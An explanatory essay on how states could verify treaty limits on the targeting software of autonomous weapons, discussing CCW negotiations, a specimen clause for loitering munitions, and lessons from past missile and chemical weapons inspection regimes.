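# How States Could Verify Limits on the Decision Logic of Military AI

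## What verification means, and why software makes it difficult

Verification in arms control means gathering and assessing information to judge whether each state that signed a treaty is keeping its obligations. Inspectors count missiles and watch their destruction, satellites photograph bases, and seismic stations record the tremors from nuclear tests. A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) said verification aims to detect violations, deter states from committing them, and build confidence among states that comply.

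An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives nearly the same wording as the common characterisation, though states still argue over it. India, Japan and Singapore want all three functions in the definition, while Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others say that selecting a target already includes identifying it. If states settled the wording and agreed that such weapons may attack only under certain conditions, each would want to know whether the others' weapons complied.

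No such treaty exists. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 they gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Computer scientists use "verification" differently, to mean analysing whether software behaves as expected. In *AI Verification*, a study of how inspectors might check limits on military AI, Mittelsteadt (2021) warns against confusing the two meanings. The strictest form of software verification is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range. An engineer might prove, for instance, that a program never sends a firing signal while a safety switch is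 on. Such a proof would be useful, but a treaty partner would also need to know that the weapons in the field are running that program and no other.

### How much checking is enough

No inspection system finds everything, so negotiators need a standard for what is good enough. The best-known one comes from Paul Nitze, who in 1981 became the first head of the American delegation to the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which led to the 1987 treaty by which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister 2005) records the definition Nitze gave the Senate. Verification is effective if one side would detect the other going beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way" in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit.

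Nitze showed how the test works in a December 1987 speech, which survives in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said the Soviet Union could hide a missile somewhere on its territory. Only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against this, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil. But a hidden missile is of little use alone. Its owner has to test it, train troops to operate it and maintain bases to support it, and the United States could detect all of that. Inspectors might miss a few missiles but not a usable secret force, which was enough to meet Nitze's standard.

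James Baker, then Secretary of State, repeated the test to the Senate in 1992 and added to it. According to Hafemeister, Baker also wanted verification to reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk to American security. This addition matters a good deal for autonomous weapons because limits on targeting exist partly to protect civilians. A drone that occasionally strikes a forbidden target may give its owner no military advantage, so verification could miss those strikes and still meet a strict reading of Nitze's test.

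Verification can also have a weaker aim, which is to leave a state unsure whether it could cheat without being caught. *Arms control verification* (Vignard, Dahlman and colleagues, 2010) quotes General John Shalikashvili's review of the treaty banning nuclear tests. He argues that a verification system remains valuable well below the level at which it reliably detects violations, in a "gray area" where the evader cannot be certain of staying hidden. In a hypothetical case where each inspection has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, a state facing five inspections has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of escaping all of them. This calculation assumes that the inspections are independent, so a state with a way of hiding violations that works every time has much less to fear.

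Deciding how much uncertainty to tolerate is a political judgement. Dahlman, who worked for decades on test-ban verification, observes in the same volume that one can describe what a verification system can technically do, but that each state decides for itself whether this is adequate.

### One drone, two programs

A small armed drone might carry a camera, a radio, a computer and a warhead. Software on the computer finds vehicles in the camera picture and gives each one a label, such as "truck" or "tank", and a score between 0 and 1 for how well the label fits. The drone's owner can choose between two programs.

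Under the operator program, the computer sends the picture and the label by radio to a person at a console, and the drone attacks only if that person sends back a command. Under the autonomous program, the computer compares the label and the score with a stored rule, such as "tank, score above 0.9", and starts the attack itself if they match. The airframe, camera, radio, warhead and the software that labels the vehicles are the same in both cases.

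A weapon's decision logic is the software that determines what the weapon treats as a target and when it attacks. A drone's developers may train the part that labels vehicles on examples and write other parts by hand, such as a confidence threshold of 0.9 or an instruction to wait for a command. Small edits can have large effects. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 changes one number in the drone's memory, but it may change which vehicles the drone destroys.

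Human involvement also comes in degrees, and *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) uses the standard terms for two of them. With a human "in the loop", a person selects and engages the target, as under the operator program. With a human "on the loop", the system does the targeting while a person supervises and can override it. The two behave differently when the drone receives no signal, either because the enemy is jamming the radio or because the supervisor is watching forty other drones. A drone that needs approval will not attack, but one designed to attack unless vetoed will. Supervised weapons therefore meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, since they can complete an attack without anyone intervening. A third version of the code might have no human in or on the loop.

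The learned part of the decision logic is usually a neural network, a program that consists mostly of numbers. The camera picture enters as a long list of brightness values. Each simple unit in the network multiplies every value x it receives by a stored number w, called a weight, adds the results and another stored number b (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), and passes the total through a fixed function to the next layer of units. The last of many layers produces the scores for "truck" and "tank". Engineers train the network by showing it many labelled pictures while a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Nobody writes the weights by hand or enters a rule such as "a tank has tracks and a turret". An inspector who received every weight would have the complete program but could not tell from the weights how the network distinguishes tanks from trucks.

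### The same hardware, and software that changes

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who has worked on the technical side of disarmament since 1985, explains the central difficulty in *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024). A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to verify, because the ability to carry weapons is visible from the outside, in bomb bays, attachment points under the wings or machine guns. But around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. A realistic treaty would therefore have to permit remotely controlled drones and restrict autonomous ones, and the two can be identical except for their control software.

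Altmann expects armed forces to refuse software inspections as far too intrusive, and adds that inspections would not be conclusive even if they agreed, because the owner could quickly upload a modified version after the inspectors left. Altmann concludes that confirming in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously is "virtually impossible". Kallenborn adds that autonomy may sometimes be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely, in which case the owner could turn it on without uploading new software.

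Nitze's missiles were nearly worthless if hidden, because they needed much else that satellites and inspectors could see. The autonomous program needs much less. It uses drones, crews and bases that are already in place, and are lawful because they also serve the operator program. The owner would still want to test the autonomous program, but a test flight over a firing range may look like any other drone exercise. There is also little to find at the production stage. Kallenborn contrasts the rows of centrifuges that enrich uranium with a simple autonomous weapon, which requires only basic programming skills; hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves.

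Software can also leave less time to detect violations. Nitze's test allows small violations as long as large ones take long enough to carry out that they can be noticed. Secretly rebuilding a missile force takes years, but a state might make ten thousand compliant drones non-compliant as fast as it can distribute an update. If inspectors give notice, repeated inspections may add little to the first, because an owner who can restore the permitted program before one visit can do so before every visit.

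The basic tool for detecting changes to software is a hash, a short code computed from data, which changes if the data change and from which nobody can practically recover the data. Mittelsteadt gives the example of the King James text of Genesis, whose 39,808 words a widely used hash function called SHA-256 turns into a string of 64 characters beginning 675d7731. Hashing the same text again produces the same string, but changing one comma produces a completely different one. An inspector could therefore compute the hash of a drone's software, take it home without revealing any secrets, and compare it with a new one on the next visit. This works equally well for a neural network that nobody can interpret, since the function processes the weights like any other data.

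A matching hash shows only that the program has not changed since the first inspection. If the program broke the rule then, it still breaks the rule now, and its hash will still match. The inspector also needs some assurance that the hash comes from the software the drone runs, not from a compliant copy that the owner keeps for inspections.

### Complexity, invisibility and secrecy

Officials often dismiss inspections of military software as too difficult, and Mittelsteadt groups their reasons into three obstacles. One is complexity. A model's weights are unreadable, and the length of the code in any modern weapon makes the problem worse. Mittelsteadt writes that even the most talented engineers cannot decipher software created by machine learning. This claim is about reading the code, and it leaves open how much inspectors could learn by running the software and watching what it does.

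Invisibility means that AI leaves no outward mark. It has no standard set of ingredients comparable to the uranium in a bomb, and an observer who sees a drone dive at a truck cannot easily tell whether a person or a program gave the order. The United Nations panel described a milder form of this problem in 2007, when it noted that violations involving some weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) may be impossible to detect or to confirm as illicit.

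States are reluctant to reveal which of their systems use AI, let alone how those systems work. They keep this secret at least partly for security. An enemy who learned what a drone's software treats as a tank could disguise tanks to fool it, and Mittelsteadt concedes that greater openness brings greater risk of cyberattack.

Invisibility, secrecy and complexity each make the others harder to deal with. Because AI is invisible, an inspector who sees only part of a drone's software cannot rule out that a program in the unseen part gives the order to fire, and so has reason to demand all of it. The owner cannot accept that demand because the software is secret. Even if the owner agreed, the software is so complex that the inspector would be left with millions of numbers that are hard to interpret. Mittelsteadt thinks this reasoning starts from a mistake, because it treats a weapon as a single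 block rather than a collection of subsystems, only some of which are involved in firing.

The official American view at the time was bleaker, as set out in the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the government on AI and defence. Its chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* judged arms control of AI-enabled weapons to be "currently technically unverifiable". That judgement was about the tools available in 2021. The full passage, which The Cipher Brief reproduces, also urged the United States to develop the technology to verify future agreements, because the Commission thought legally binding limits would probably need it.

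Altmann and Mittelsteadt agree on the main obstacle, which is that an inspection can certify a weapon's software for little longer than the inspection lasts. Mittelsteadt wants to keep the certification valid for longer by recording the approved software and detecting any later change. Altmann would give up on certifying the weapon beforehand and instead have states keep secure records of every attack, so that an international body could later check that a human had been in control.

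## Writing a limit that an inspector can test

The wording of a rule determines what evidence could prove that a state has broken it. If a treaty let a drone attack only tanks, and only within 20 minutes of launch, an inspector could largely determine whether a strike complied from the wreck, the launch time and the impact time. If the treaty instead called for "appropriate human control", two governments could agree on every fact about the strike and still disagree about whether it complied.

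Less obvious differences in wording can matter as much. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought, treats some objects as military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Others become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) cites the danger to civilians. An army might use a civilian bus to move soldiers and then return it to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. The restriction would also help an inspector, who can recognise a burnt-out tank as a military object but would have to establish what the army was using a burnt-out bus for at the moment of the strike.

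### From the December draft to the September text

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that drafts text on lethal autonomous weapon systems, adopted a "set of elements of an instrument" in report CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The elements are wording that could go into a treaty, but they are not a treaty themselves, and they leave open whether the result would be binding. In a session a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the elements began as a "rolling text" that he wrote in 2024 from states' proposals and that the group reworked for two and a half years.

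The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibits the use of a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures for securing it. States should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. They should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning. They should be able to deactivate it in a timely manner, or build in a mechanism that destroys or disables it. They should also keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

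The draft's caps have no numbers, so a state that let its drones hunt for targets across a whole province for thirty days would still have restricted both duration and area. The draft also uses "should", which normally marks a recommendation, so a state that set no caps would not clearly have violated it. Each state conducts its own legal reviews and incident investigations, and outsiders have no part in checking.

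States changed the draft considerably between December and September. By July 2026 they had removed the restriction to military objects, and the ICRC asked them to restore it in the stricter form of "military objectives by nature". The July draft also added a requirement that the weapons' functioning be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability would help an inspector because it implies that someone can reconstruct afterwards why the weapon attacked.

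On 3 September the chair removed another paragraph. Under its December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session, includes the chair's explanation. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and the chair thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. The deletion makes verification harder, because inspectors can visit a factory or a depot in peacetime but would find little there to show whether states are following a rule about use.

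The wording on human involvement also changed. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair and Turkey both gave the final wording as "control and human judgment", where "human" modifies only "judgment". A government could therefore argue that an automatic safeguard, such as a boundary stored in the drone's memory, supplies the control.

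The kinds of limit changed less than their wording. According to Human Rights Watch, the 1 September draft included restrictions on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements, an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and a means of deactivation. But Austria complained after the adoption that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The table below therefore uses the December wording to show what sort of evidence each kind of limit requires.

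### The evidence each limit calls for

| Limit (December 2025 wording, shortened) | What an inspector would have to show | Evidence | When an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects in attack can be anticipated and limited | Whether commanders had good grounds, at launch, to expect the effects that followed | Test results from similar conditions, mission plan, weapon settings | Testing before use; the particular attack only afterwards |
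| Types of target | Whether the weapon attacks anything outside the permitted types | List of target types in the software, tests, wreckage, images of strikes | The list before use; mistakes mostly afterwards |
| Duration and area | Whether each strike fell inside the time limit and the boundary | Trial flights beyond the limits; times and positions of launch and impact | The built-in limit before use; each strike afterwards |
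| Number of engagements | How many targets the weapon attacked without a new human decision | Number of munitions carried, attack records, strike sites | Before use if the hardware fixes the number; otherwise afterwards |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system | Whether the settings at the end match those a human authorised, and who made any change | Copies of software and mission files from before and after the flight | The safeguard before use; actual changes only afterwards |
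| Timely deactivation | Whether a stop command or automatic cut-off works soon enough | Demonstration on a range, including with the radio jammed | Mostly before use |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Whether a person understood the situation and could have decided otherwise | Training records, console displays, times of approvals, interviews | Hardly at all in these words |

The prohibition on unpredictable effects concerns what people could reasonably expect, so an inspector cannot judge compliance from the result of an attack. A munition may hit the right vehicle by luck, and a well-tested type that fails once in a thousand flights may hit a bus. An inspector gets better evidence by comparing the conditions in which the owner tested the weapon with those in which the owner used it. If engineers tested a munition only in open desert and a commander then used it in a town,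 an inspector could show that nobody had grounds to predict what it would do there.

For that comparison the parties would need an agreed list of conditions. They might start with the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, which catalogues realistic situations where armed forces could use these weapons for targeting. The chair also made a helpful change to the text on 3 September. The earlier wording required states to ensure that people understand the weapons, which the chair thought difficult to ensure. The new wording is that the weapons' use and effects "can be understood", which an inspector could judge from manuals and test reports without examining what any particular officer knew.

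The caps are the easiest limits to test once somebody supplies the numbers. Drafters still have to choose between limiting what the owner sets and limiting what the weapon does. For example, a drone might be permitted to target only tanks, but its software labels a bus "tank" with a score of 0.93 and the drone destroys it. If the rule is that the software may list only permitted types, the owner has complied, and an inspector could have confirmed this before launch by reading the list. The owner has broken the rule if it says the weapon may strike only tanks, as the wrecked bus would prove. This second rule protects the people on the bus better, but few governments would accept it without an allowance for error, because every recognition program makes some mistakes.

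Counting engagements raises a similar problem of definition. A launcher with four missiles can attack at most four times before someone reloads it, and an inspector can count the tubes. In a swarm of a hundred drones that each strike once, the number of engagements per weapon is one or a hundred, depending on whether the treaty defines the weapon as a single drone or the whole swarm.

The limit on changing mission parameters depends on the word "significant", which is a matter of opinion. By comparing copies of the software and settings from before and after a flight, an inspector can establish with near certainty whether they differ, but not whether the difference is significant. In September the chair replaced adverbs such as "substantially" with "material" because "substantially" was too ambiguous, but "material" also calls for a judgement. According to a United Nations transcript of the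 session, Turkey said just before the adoption that it understood the paragraph to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. On this reading, a drone that changes its route to avoid a missile battery would comply, even if the new route took it over a village. A rule against any change to a named part of the software would spare the inspector this argument.

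Deactivation is one of the few requirements that an owner could demonstrate to an inspector. The owner launches a drone on a test range, and the inspector chooses when to send the stop command and times how long it takes to work. The limit would still have to define "timely" in seconds. A munition that dives at 50 metres per second from 500 metres away hits its target in ten seconds, so a fifteen-second delay would be too long during the dive but would hardly matter while the munition was circling. Jamming can also block the command. The December draft lets states rely on a self-deactivation mechanism instead, which an inspector could test by cutting the radio link and waiting.

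The remaining requirement, human judgement and control, is the one many delegations care about most. A log can record that an operator pressed "approve" two seconds after a picture appeared, but not what the operator thought, and the term "context-appropriate" lets a government say that two seconds was enough in that context. Governments could make progress by breaking the requirement into smaller duties. The German parliament's research service lists criteria for effective control in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper on human control over lethal autonomous weapons. They include information about the system and understanding of it, predictability, monitoring with a chance to step in, and clear responsibility. An inspector could check whether a console displays the target and whether its cancel button works, but a tired operator could still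 approve everything on a console that passes both checks.

### Why "capable of" raises the burden

Paragraph 25 of the elements text determines which weapons the limits apply to. It covers one or more weapons and any other technology "operating together" with them, if the combined system "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its human operator and with loss of life as the result. The December draft used "functionally integrated" instead of "operating together" and "can" instead of "is capable of".

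In the last week of talks, some delegations wanted to loosen the tie to capability. The United Nations transcript of 1 September records a debate over wording that described components as operating together "to identify, select and engage" a target. Israel preferred this wording because it linked the components more clearly to the functions that characterise the system. Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada and Belgium backed a British proposal to restore "can", and their side largely prevailed. Shortly before the adoption, the chair recorded that "is capable of" governs the whole description, and that neither the purpose of a design nor its primary function counts.

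A rule on use concerns events, so an inspector can prove a breach by documenting one attack that broke the rule. A rule on capability covers everything the weapon could do. One demonstration can prove that a weapon can attack by itself, but to clear the weapon, the inspector has to rule out every combination of software, settings and connected equipment that might let it do so. A drone with twenty independent on/off settings has 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of settings, before counting any new software.

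When the small drone with two possible programs carries the operator program, it waits for a person's command. An update could let it attack alone, but the chair's explanation leaves open whether that makes it "capable of" doing so now. If it does, nearly every armed drone with a camera and a good computer is in scope. An inspector could recognise such drones from their hardware, but states would have to accept limits on much of what they already fly. If "capable of" covers only the software now on board, the inspector has to examine that software, and the finding holds only until the next update.

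Networks make the task larger still, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Under the old phrase "functionally integrated", a component counted as part of a weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery did not count, since the battery can fire without it. The newer phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern force, one sensor may detect a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire, with different equipment filling these roles an hour later. Sari concludes that it is not always possible to say in advance which combination forms the weapon. Read literally, the word "capable" could cover a radar or an analysis program just because it might feed such an attack, and states might then have to legally review it as part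 of a weapon.

The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari's objection seems stronger for verification, because an inspector needs to know which parts belong to the weapon before asking to see all of them. A drone with no targeting software on board might pass every test on the ground and still attack autonomously when a distant server sends it coordinates.

One clear advantage of the capability test is that it makes a state's intentions irrelevant. Under a test of purpose, the owner of an autonomous drone could say that engineers designed it for reconnaissance or that operators normally control it, and the inspector would need internal documents to prove otherwise.

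Paragraph 25 also contains an exception that depends on how a system is used. A system falls outside the description when the people who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets. The chair gave the example of a particular formation that the personnel have identified. Earlier in the week, Norway gave the example of a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a certain road. If the personnel choose only a category, such as enemy tanks, and leave the system to find them, the system stays inside the description. The same munition could therefore be inside the description on one flight and outside it on the next, and an inspector could not tell which by examining the munition. The evidence would be an order or message showing what the personnel chose before the attack.

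### Limiting software, visible features or use

Drafters who want to restrict the small drone could write the rule about its software, its visible features or its use. A software rule might forbid any program that can start an attack without a command. This directly addresses the worry about machines that choose their own targets, and it applies before anyone is hurt. But checking it requires access to code that the owner wants to keep secret and can replace in minutes.

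In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre argue for regulating what outsiders can see. An owner cannot change a drone's size, weight, endurance or payload with a software update. They suggest that states that fear swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small anti-personnel drones, including remotely controlled ones. If a ban exempted the less intelligent models, their owner could upgrade them with new software. Lamberth and Scharre also consider rules on visible behaviour, such as how an uncrewed ship acts near other vessels, which the crews of those vessels could observe.

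This approach is imprecise. A weight limit would ban a small drone that a careful operator steers all the way to its target, but allow a large one that selects its own targets. Governments would have to give up weapons that many of them consider lawful and useful. When setting the limit, they would also have to anticipate changes in the market, since a payload that needs a large aircraft today may fit on a smaller one in a few years. A rule on behaviour avoids some of these problems, but only where the behaviour reveals something about the decision logic. A ship's close approach meets that condition, unlike a drone's dive.

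A rule on use restricts the attacks a drone may carry out, rather than the drone or its software. States could keep their existing fleets, and each restriction could address a specific danger, such as a long delay between a human decision and a strike. But a breach occurs only when someone attacks, perhaps in the middle of a war, and the attacker then holds most of the evidence. Such a rule also doesn't stop a state from building a large autonomous force and waiting to use it.

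The choice depends partly on what the parties fear. If they fear a surprise attack by thousands of small drones, a cap on visible hardware may be justified even though it would also rule out some lawful weapons, because evidence gathered after the attack would be nearly worthless. A rule on use is better suited to a small but steady number of strikes on the wrong vehicles, because the strikes continue for months and each one leaves evidence. Drafters can also combine approaches, for instance by restricting use and adding one narrow rule about software that makes the restriction easier to check.

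### A specimen clause

The following clause is an invented example of this combined kind of rule. It applies to a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it has a target and then destroys itself by flying into the target.

> A loitering munition may strike only a target that a named operator has approved. It may strike only within 20 minutes of the approval and within 5 kilometres of where the target was when approved. Its recognition software must not change between launch and impact.

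The clause has no cap on the number of engagements because the munition can strike only once. It sets a window of time rather than an exact moment because an operator cannot control when a truck will emerge from behind a building, but can decide that the approval lapses after 20 minutes. The issue came up in Geneva, where some delegations wanted paragraph 25 to ask whether personnel had also determined the "moment of engagement". China objected that weapons set off by the target have existed since the First World War, and that their operators never know the moment in advance. Singapore made the related point that a state can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but cannot fix them in advance.

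A strike complies only if five conditions all hold. In the table, *t* is the time between approval and impact, and *d* is the distance between the target's position at approval and the point of impact.

| Condition | What would prove a breach | What an inspector could test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A named operator approved a target | A strike with no valid approval before it | Whether the munition refuses to attack without an approval |
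| The munition struck that target | Images or wreckage that show a different object | How often the munition loses a target and picks up a similar one |
| *t* ≤ 20 minutes | Times of approval and impact | Whether the munition breaks off after 20 minutes |
| *d* ≤ 5 km | Positions at approval and impact | Whether the munition breaks off outside the circle |
| Recognition software at impact = recognition software at launch | A difference between the two versions | Whether the munition rejects changes in flight |

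A strike that fails any one of the five conditions breaches the limit, so an accuser can concentrate on the weakest part of the other side's account. Finding that the strike complied requires evidence on all five.

The approval lapses when either the time limit or the distance limit is reached. A truck driving straight ahead at 60 kilometres per hour covers 5 kilometres in five minutes, so the approval lapses long before the 20 minutes are over. A parked truck remains a permitted target for the full 20 minutes. The clause has to state where the 5 kilometres are measured from. If it said only "5 kilometres from the approval", a state could measure from the operator's console, which may be in another country.

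Measurements also have errors. If the munition's position is accurate to within 50 metres, a recorded distance of 4.90 kilometres complies and one of 5.20 does not, but a reading of 4.98 is inconclusive. The parties could agree in advance to treat the recorded figure as decisive. They would also need a rule for a munition that loses satellite navigation through jamming and can no longer determine its position. The safest rule would forbid it to strike, and an inspector could test this at a test range by blocking the signal.

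Identity is the hardest of the five conditions. A circle with a radius of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, which may contain many trucks of the same model. If the approved truck passes under a bridge and a similar one comes out, the munition may follow the wrong vehicle and still meet the other four conditions. Pictures taken at approval and just before impact would help, though two dusty trucks can look alike from above. The drafters could tighten the clause so that approval ends whenever the munition loses sight of the target for more than a few seconds. Armed forces would lose some strikes, but an inspector could test the condition with a tunnel and two trucks.

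"Recognition software" needs a definition as well. The definition should cover the neural network's weights, the list of target types and the confidence threshold, but leave out the navigation software, which has to respond to wind and obstacles throughout the flight. The clause can then forbid every change to the recognition software, material or not, and the inspector only has to check whether two versions are identical.

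Under paragraph 25, a flight that obeyed the specimen clause would probably fall outside the description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, because a person would have determined the specific target. The munition might still be able to find and attack targets by itself, but a state would breach the clause by letting it do so. The clause turns an exception in the elements text into a duty.

The clause sets no standard for the quality of the operator's decision. An operator who approves forty targets in a minute complies with it, and so does one who approves an ambulance as a target, although approving the ambulance would ordinarily violate IHL. A limit on approvals per hour would be easy to add and to check. A military court or another investigator who could interview the operator would still have to determine whether the operator had looked properly at the picture.

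## What earlier inspection regimes can lend

An inspector could test most of the specimen clause if the parties let one in, but in arms control they often do not. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements dating from 1817 to 2021. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts these agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has a right of access and can confirm what states declare. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, parties can raise concerns with each other but have no binding procedure. The lowest level, which has no oversight, is the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in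 the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

These figures come from a two-day workshop in April 2026 and are less precise than they look. They weight minor pacts and major treaties equally. The highest level is supposed to require an independent body, but it includes American–Soviet treaties under which the two sides inspected each other.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues), from the same workshop, scored 31 of the agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, provisions for satellites and similar means, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover. Three missile treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, scored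 18.82, slightly more than the Antarctic Treaty (17.35), which permits them, so small differences in the score mean little. The missile treaties' large lead is more informative, and the paper attributes it mainly to politics, since both superpowers had the same reasons to demand inspections and the same ability to carry them out.

### Counting missiles

Until the 1980s the superpowers monitored each other's missiles almost entirely with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. They could not agree on inspections on their own territory, and a dispute over how many to allow was one reason the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes the INF Treaty as the first agreement with extensive cooperative measures on American and Soviet soil. The two sides exchanged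 detailed data on the missiles they were giving up, announced when they would move or destroy them, and let inspectors visit the bases to check the data.

They also watched each other's factories. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, to confirm that no truck left with a banned SS-20 missile. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains how they did this without going inside. The inspectors could ignore anything too small to hold a banned missile. A monitored fence ensured that anything larger could leave only through a few gates, where they measured it and, if they were still unsure, X-rayed it.

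START, signed in 1991, covered long-range missiles and bombers and added rules on telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. The treaty barred the two sides from encrypting most of these signals and required them to exchange recordings, along with the information needed to interpret them. Each side could use the data to judge, among other things, how many warheads the other's new missiles carried. New START, in force from 2011, dropped the limits on new types of missile and required telemetry exchanges for at most five tests a year.

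Missile telemetry is the closest precedent for sharing test data from an autonomous weapon. It was hard to fake because the other side could record the broadcast with its own equipment. If a state handed over a file of drone test results, its treaty partners would have nothing to compare it with unless they had also watched the tests.

START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so its totals could be far off. In July 2009, the United States had more than 5,900 deployed warheads under these rules, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START counted the actual warheads and capped them at 1,550. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the procedure. Each side gave the other a list of how many warheads were on each missile. Inspectors then arrived at a base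 on short notice and chose one missile to check. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect the warheads as they fall through the atmosphere, as long as the inspectors could still count them. This let the inspectors check the number of warheads, which the treaty limited, without learning anything about their design.

The treaty allowed ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Even in a force of several hundred missiles, ten inspections made cheating a considerable risk, because the inspected side did not know which missile the inspectors would choose. If a state secretly overloaded 5 per cent of its missiles to gain a few extra warheads, ten random choices would find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Thirty choices over three years would raise this to 79 per cent.

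The parties to New START had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). They had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and when the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported that Russia supplied none of the required data and notifications from the end of that month. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

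American officials still judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that they did so by national technical means, without inspectors. Some verification of a missile treaty is therefore possible even after one side stops allowing inspections. Much less would be possible for a software treaty, because satellites cannot photograph a program the way they photograph a submarine.

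Inspections also need something definite to inspect. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but did not define which warheads counted. Each government declared its own number. The Congressional Research Service concludes that neither could confirm the other's figure, even with the information from START inspections.

### Civilian industry and its secrets

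Nearly all chemical plants make legal products, but some legal ingredients can also be used in weapons. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member states, therefore had to cover private industry. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) make routine visits to the plants and watch the weapons being destroyed.

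One reason to have a separate organisation carry out inspections is the number of states involved. If each of the CCW's 128 parties wanted to inspect every other, they would form 8,128 pairs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from the Alva Myrdal database and found that the parties to two-sided treaties almost always inspect each other. In treaties with many parties, institutions supply the inspectors in 47 per cent of cases. A neutral inspector's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

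Companies and armed forces feared that inspections would expose their secrets, so the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for managed access, which lets the host hide unrelated secrets while still showing what the treaty requires. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present. The host may also log off its computers. This doesn't hinder a search for nerve gas, but under a treaty on targeting software it would hide the software that inspectors need to examine. Negotiators could borrow the principle of managed access but would have to write a new list of what the host may hide.

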